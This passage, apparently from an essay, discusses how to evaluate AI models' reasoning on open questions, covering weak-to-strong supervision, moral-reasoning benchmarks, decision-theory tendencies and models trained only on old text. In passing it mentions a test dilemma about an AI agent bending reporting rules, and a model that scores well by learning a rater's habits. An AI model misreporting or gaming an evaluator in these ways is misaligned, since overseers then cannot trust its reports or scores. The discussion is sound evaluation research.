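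Measuring all three accuracies requires known answers. On open questions, the designers could observe only how often the student disagreed with its supervisor. Suppose the two disagree on 25 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor is right about 60 of the 100. If the student is right in 23 of the disagreements, its accuracy is 60 + 23 − 2, or 81 per cent. If it is right in only 2, its accuracy is 60 + 2 − 23, or 39 per cent, and the share of the gap recovered is minus 70 per cent. The designers would observe 25 disagreements in either case. They would also have no correct labels for training a model to reach the ceiling.

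More recently, AI systems have begun to do this research themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents, working in parallel, looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and outperformed a limited human comparison. Kirgis and colleagues class the task as verifiable because the agents could score each attempt by the trained model's accuracy. The agents made progress by this measure, but it requires known answers, and the research is meant to help supervise models when answers aren't available. Their methods may well work on open questions too, but the scores are not evidence that they do.

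### Moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to open questions. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked to show they care, or whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, an expert, usually with a doctorate, wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria are weighted from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (essential). A language model then judged which criteria another model had met in its thinking, the text it writes before it answers.

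The researchers compared the results with the same models' scores for mathematics, programming, general reasoning and popularity with users. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The researchers concluded that such scores don't predict moral reasoning.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The detailed results cover only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Some companies also show only a summary of their models' thinking, which may leave out considerations that were in the full version. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. *MoReBench* suggests that large models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while small ones write out the steps that earn marks. When the researchers corrected for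 length, the largest model did best in four of the five families they compared. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect how much the models wrote.

Some of the failures look like failures of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers had advertised its results in mathematics and programming competitions, met only 26.9 per cent of the criteria on weighing moral considerations against one another. In one dilemma, unlike GPT-5 mini, it failed to infer that chess players who rely too much on an AI tutor may stop thinking for themselves and lose tournaments.

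*MoReBench* measures the quality of reasoning, not the truth of the conclusion. The researchers checked this by having experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a machine could get full marks while always giving the wrong advice. On open questions, the results show at most that designers shouldn't treat a machine's mathematics score as a measure of how well it argues about ethics.

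### What a theory implies

We can write an answer key for a disputed subject by asking what follows from a given theory. *MoReBench* has a companion set of 150 dilemmas that does roughly this for five moral theories. The models averaged 65.9 per cent when told to reason as Kantians and 64.8 per cent as utilitarians, but only 58.0 per cent as Aristotelian virtue ethicists and 56.7 per cent as followers of David Gauthier, who derives morality from bargains among self-interested people. A designer who asked one of these models to compare the theories might get a weak case for virtue ethics because the model is bad at arguing for it, and could easily conclude that the theory itself is weak.

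Law is another example, because judges who read the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions if they disagree about what law is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a benchmark with one task that tests whether models understand legal philosophy and another that tests whether they can apply it to legal reasoning. A model that did well would be useful to a judge who already had a legal philosophy, but the judge couldn't use its scores to choose one.

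### Agreeing with the experts

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of three tests that is probably the most ambitious attempt to measure this kind of skill. The first, with 60 per cent of the weight, uses the enlarged version of their dataset of rated arguments to measure how closely a model's ratings match the experts'. The second, with 20 per cent, measures consistency. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The researchers had models generate nearly 14,000 such constraints, but count only the 567 that they checked themselves. The last 20 per cent comes from DTBench's capability questions.

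The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index. Cooper and colleagues put the maximum at about 91, because even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on the rated arguments (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

Models have also become much better at mathematics since then, so the skills may have a common cause, or one may carry over to the other. But any two scores that rise over time will be correlated, even if neither skill helps the other. Comparing models from the same period is more informative. According to Cooper and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. So the two skills seem to be distinct, even though they have improved together over the years.

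The ceiling of 85 on the rated arguments suggests a way to detect a human simulator. A model can't predict random noise in the ratings, but it can learn a rater's habits, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. A model that had learned Cooper's habits could in principle score higher than a perfect judge of arguments. If a model scores 92, the designers should suspect that it is predicting the rater, and they could check by testing how well it predicts the ratings of people with other tastes.

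Of the three tests, only DTBench measures truth, and it is now nearly too easy. Random guessing scores 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI, and Fable 5 scores 98. The first test measures agreement about the quality of arguments, which probably bears most directly on open questions, but only as far as we trust the raters. The second measures coherence, and a machine can be coherent but wrong about everything that matters.

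### Skill and opinion in decision theory

DTBench can also be used to compare a model's skill at decision theory with its opinions, which the attitude questions record. Oesterheld and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with an earlier dataset of Newcomb-like questions, and found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, and with it one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

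More capable models take one box more often, which may be evidence for that choice if models make fewer mistakes as they become more capable. But specialists in decision theory favour taking two boxes by a much larger margin than other philosophers do. If one of the choices is right, then greater skill goes with more wrong answers among either models or philosophers. At least one of these trends must therefore come from something other than getting closer to the truth.

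Among other explanations, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* suggests that one-boxing may be popular with people who write about decision theory online, and that it may be easier to reach by reasoning in words. A more capable model would presumably absorb the views in its training text more thoroughly. Or perhaps all the models favor the same answer and the more capable ones give it more consistently. Either could produce the trend even if two-boxing is right.

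The measure of opinion is also imperfect. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* cites a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will make an agent behave more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as favouring causal decision theory. But someone can think the programmer needs no warning without accepting that theory. The commenter thinks such questions made the model look less favourable to evidential decision theory than it is.

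*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* examines what models do. The researchers had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. A causal decision theorist defects whatever the figure is. An evidential decision theorist cooperates if the figure is high enough, because cooperating is then good evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

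Six of the models behaved roughly like evidential decision theorists. They always defected at 0 per cent similarity and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. GPT-4o, an older model, chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its attempts at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. Neither theory supports this pattern, so we can tell something has gone wrong without knowing which theory is true.

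Irrelevant details affected the other models too. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A designer who asked only once could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a philosophical position.

Models' answers have also changed from one version to the next. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports an informal poll of five older systems. On Newcomb's problem, Gemini 1.5 recommended taking both boxes, arguing that taking one assumes that the prediction influences the outcome. By early 2026 Gemini 3 favoured one box, although nobody had settled the problem. The poll also found disagreement between models. GPT-4o said that the teletransporter would kill you, while DeepSeek-R1,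 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 said you would survive. At least one of them must have been wrong, but we can't tell which from the poll. It recorded only what the models said when asked how they would answer if they had opinions.

### Models that don't know the future

Shulman's plan includes a test of whether a model can work out later discoveries from earlier evidence, and researchers have started to build suitable models. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They then trained it further to hold conversations. Talkie could take the test about Wegener's theory of continental drift.

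*Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect. A model might never mention plate tectonics and still treat the matching coastlines of Africa and South America as more important than geologists did at the time.

Modern text may leak into a training set meant to contain only old text. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), researchers checked for this in TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. They measured how well the model predicted a description of each event and also asked it questions about the events. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak. The descriptions became harder to predict around the cutoff, as expected, though the change began shortly before it.

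*Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports a similar gradual change in a classical Chinese model and partly explains it. The developers used year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840, and measured how poorly the model predicted the text about each year. Its predictions began to get worse before 1840. Most of its material on the Qing dynasty came from court chronicles that stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. So the model's knowledge becomes sparse some years before its official cutoff, and a designer who credited it with predicting an event of 1835 might be right.

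Some models trained on scientific text have more recent cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained on papers, patents and web pages written up to the end of its year. Each model also has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces. A shared tokenizer might have included a piece for a word like "Covid", which would have given the 2015 model information about the future. But these models learn by filling in missing words in short passages, and can't write arguments that could be judged. They would be more useful for testing whether a discovery was already implicit in earlier papers than for comparing rules of reasoning.

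Much of the interest in these models is in uses other than discovery. Psychologists, for example, hope to use them as stand-ins for people of the past. The best model for that purpose is a good human simulator, which shares the mistakes of 1913. Shulman's test requires a model that can recognize those mistakes, so developers who reward a model for sounding like its period may be training it to fail the test.

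Tests on later science would measure truth, but history also offers a few tests in philosophy. Designers could give a model trained on text from before 1902 the axioms of Frege's arithmetic and see if it finds the contradiction that Russell found. They could ask Talkie whether knowledge is justified true belief and see if it comes up with something like the stopped-clock example, which Russell published in 1948. They could then train copies of the same model to follow different rules of reasoning and see which copy does best. If every copy failed, this might only show that a model with 13 billion parameters isn't clever enough. There are also too few such episodes to tell many candidates apart. But philosophers largely agree about how these two turned out, so they are rare examples of once-open philosophical questions that are now nearly checkable.

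Models trained only on text from before 1930 might also help to explain why newer ones prefer one box. Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in 1969, so the older models can't have been trained on any arguments about it. If several of them also leaned further towards one box as they became more capable, online opinions about decision theory couldn't be the reason. One-boxing might still be easier for them to reach by reasoning in words. Their answers would also be informative only if they were good enough at decision theory, which designers could check first using the DTBench questions that have agreed answers.
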